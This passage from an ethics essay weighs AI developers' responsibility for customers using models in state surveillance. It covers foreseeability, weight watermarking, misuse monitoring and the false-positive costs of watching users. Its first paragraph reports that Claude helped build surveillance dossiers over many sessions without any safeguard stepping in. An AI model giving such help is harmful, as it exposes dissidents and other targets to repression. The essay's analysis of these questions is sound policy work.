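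On the view that knowingly helping is enough for complicity, Anthropic was not complicit in Lakana 360 if it had no way of knowing what the consultant was building. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether it should have known. Anthropic admits that in one of the Chinese cases Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. Now that the company has published such cases, neither it nor its competitors can claim to be surprised by the next one.

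### Foreseeable uses in conflict

Trusilo and Danks make foreseeability central to their account in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*. They call AI a "crossover technology" and think existing accounts of dual-use technology may not fit it, because AI multiplies what other technologies can do. Lakana 360 illustrates this outside war. Mali's phone companies already had the call records, but software that combines them and a model that writes the dossiers make them far more useful to the intelligence service.

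On their account, a developer can be responsible for a foreseeable use even if it intended something else. The three measures they recommend to developers suit some forms of access better than others:

- Testing a model's capabilities from several perspectives is possible however the developer supplies it. For surveillance, the testers could include people who have lived under it.
- A watermark in the model's weights could show where a copy came from. This might help an investigator who got hold of the copy, but it would not stop anyone from using it, and an intelligence service is unlikely to hand its copy over.
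- Monitoring and reporting depend on seeing what users do, so they are much easier with hosted access than with open weights.

Foreseeability has the opposite weakness to tailoring, because it covers almost every developer. Any developer of a capable model can foresee that some police force will misuse it, just as a carmaker can foresee that bank robbers will drive its cars. Suppliers differ in how likely and how serious the misuse is, and in what they do about it. The three measures allow for these differences, but they do not specify how much testing or monitoring is enough.

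### The cost of watching customers

A company that monitors its customers for signs of repression has to monitor innocent people too. Suppose it has 10 million customers, of whom 1,000 work for repressive agencies, and its software flags 90 per cent of those 1,000 and mistakenly flags one in every thousand of the others. It will flag 900 agency workers and about 10,000 other people. Somebody then has to read their conversations to tell the two groups apart, and the innocent people may include journalists and activists, who also ask a lot of questions about protests and the police.

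AI companies already monitor their users extensively. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, for violations of every kind. OpenAI's investigators read what seemed to be a user's annual performance review, in which the user boasted of writing phishing emails for clients in China. Such access is easy to accept in a case like this, but it would also let a company read a dissident's letters, which a government could then demand.

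American courts have sometimes refused, for similar reasons, to hold businesses responsible for what their customers do. In the early 1900s, some officials wanted telephone and telegraph companies to cut off suspected bookmakers. One court replied that such companies should not police their customers' morals, any more than a railway could turn away a passenger just because he was going to a gambling house. In *Castaneda v. Olsher*, the California Supreme Court declined to make landlords liable for renting to gang members, because it expected that landlords facing liability would reject families whose ethnicity, clothes or teenage children made them look like a risk.

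AI companies might react the same way and close the accounts of anyone who writes about politics in Persian. Their monitoring could also expand, because people will soon ask a team hired to look for secret police to look for other things, and the team may come to see that as its job.

These are good reasons to keep such duties narrow, but they do not justify a supplier ignoring what it already knows. B has read the ministry's plans and can act on them without watching anyone else. A company can also look for particular patterns, such as an account that sorts thousands of named people by their politics, without having its staff read everyone's messages. And a model can refuse a request without any employee seeing it.

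The objection is strongest against making every user prove who they are. An intelligence agency can usually supply a respectable contractor's name, whereas a dissident who writes under a pseudonym may have to stop using the AI. Letting users appeal to someone outside the company would help those it cuts off by mistake, but not those who stop asking sensitive questions because they think somebody is reading them.
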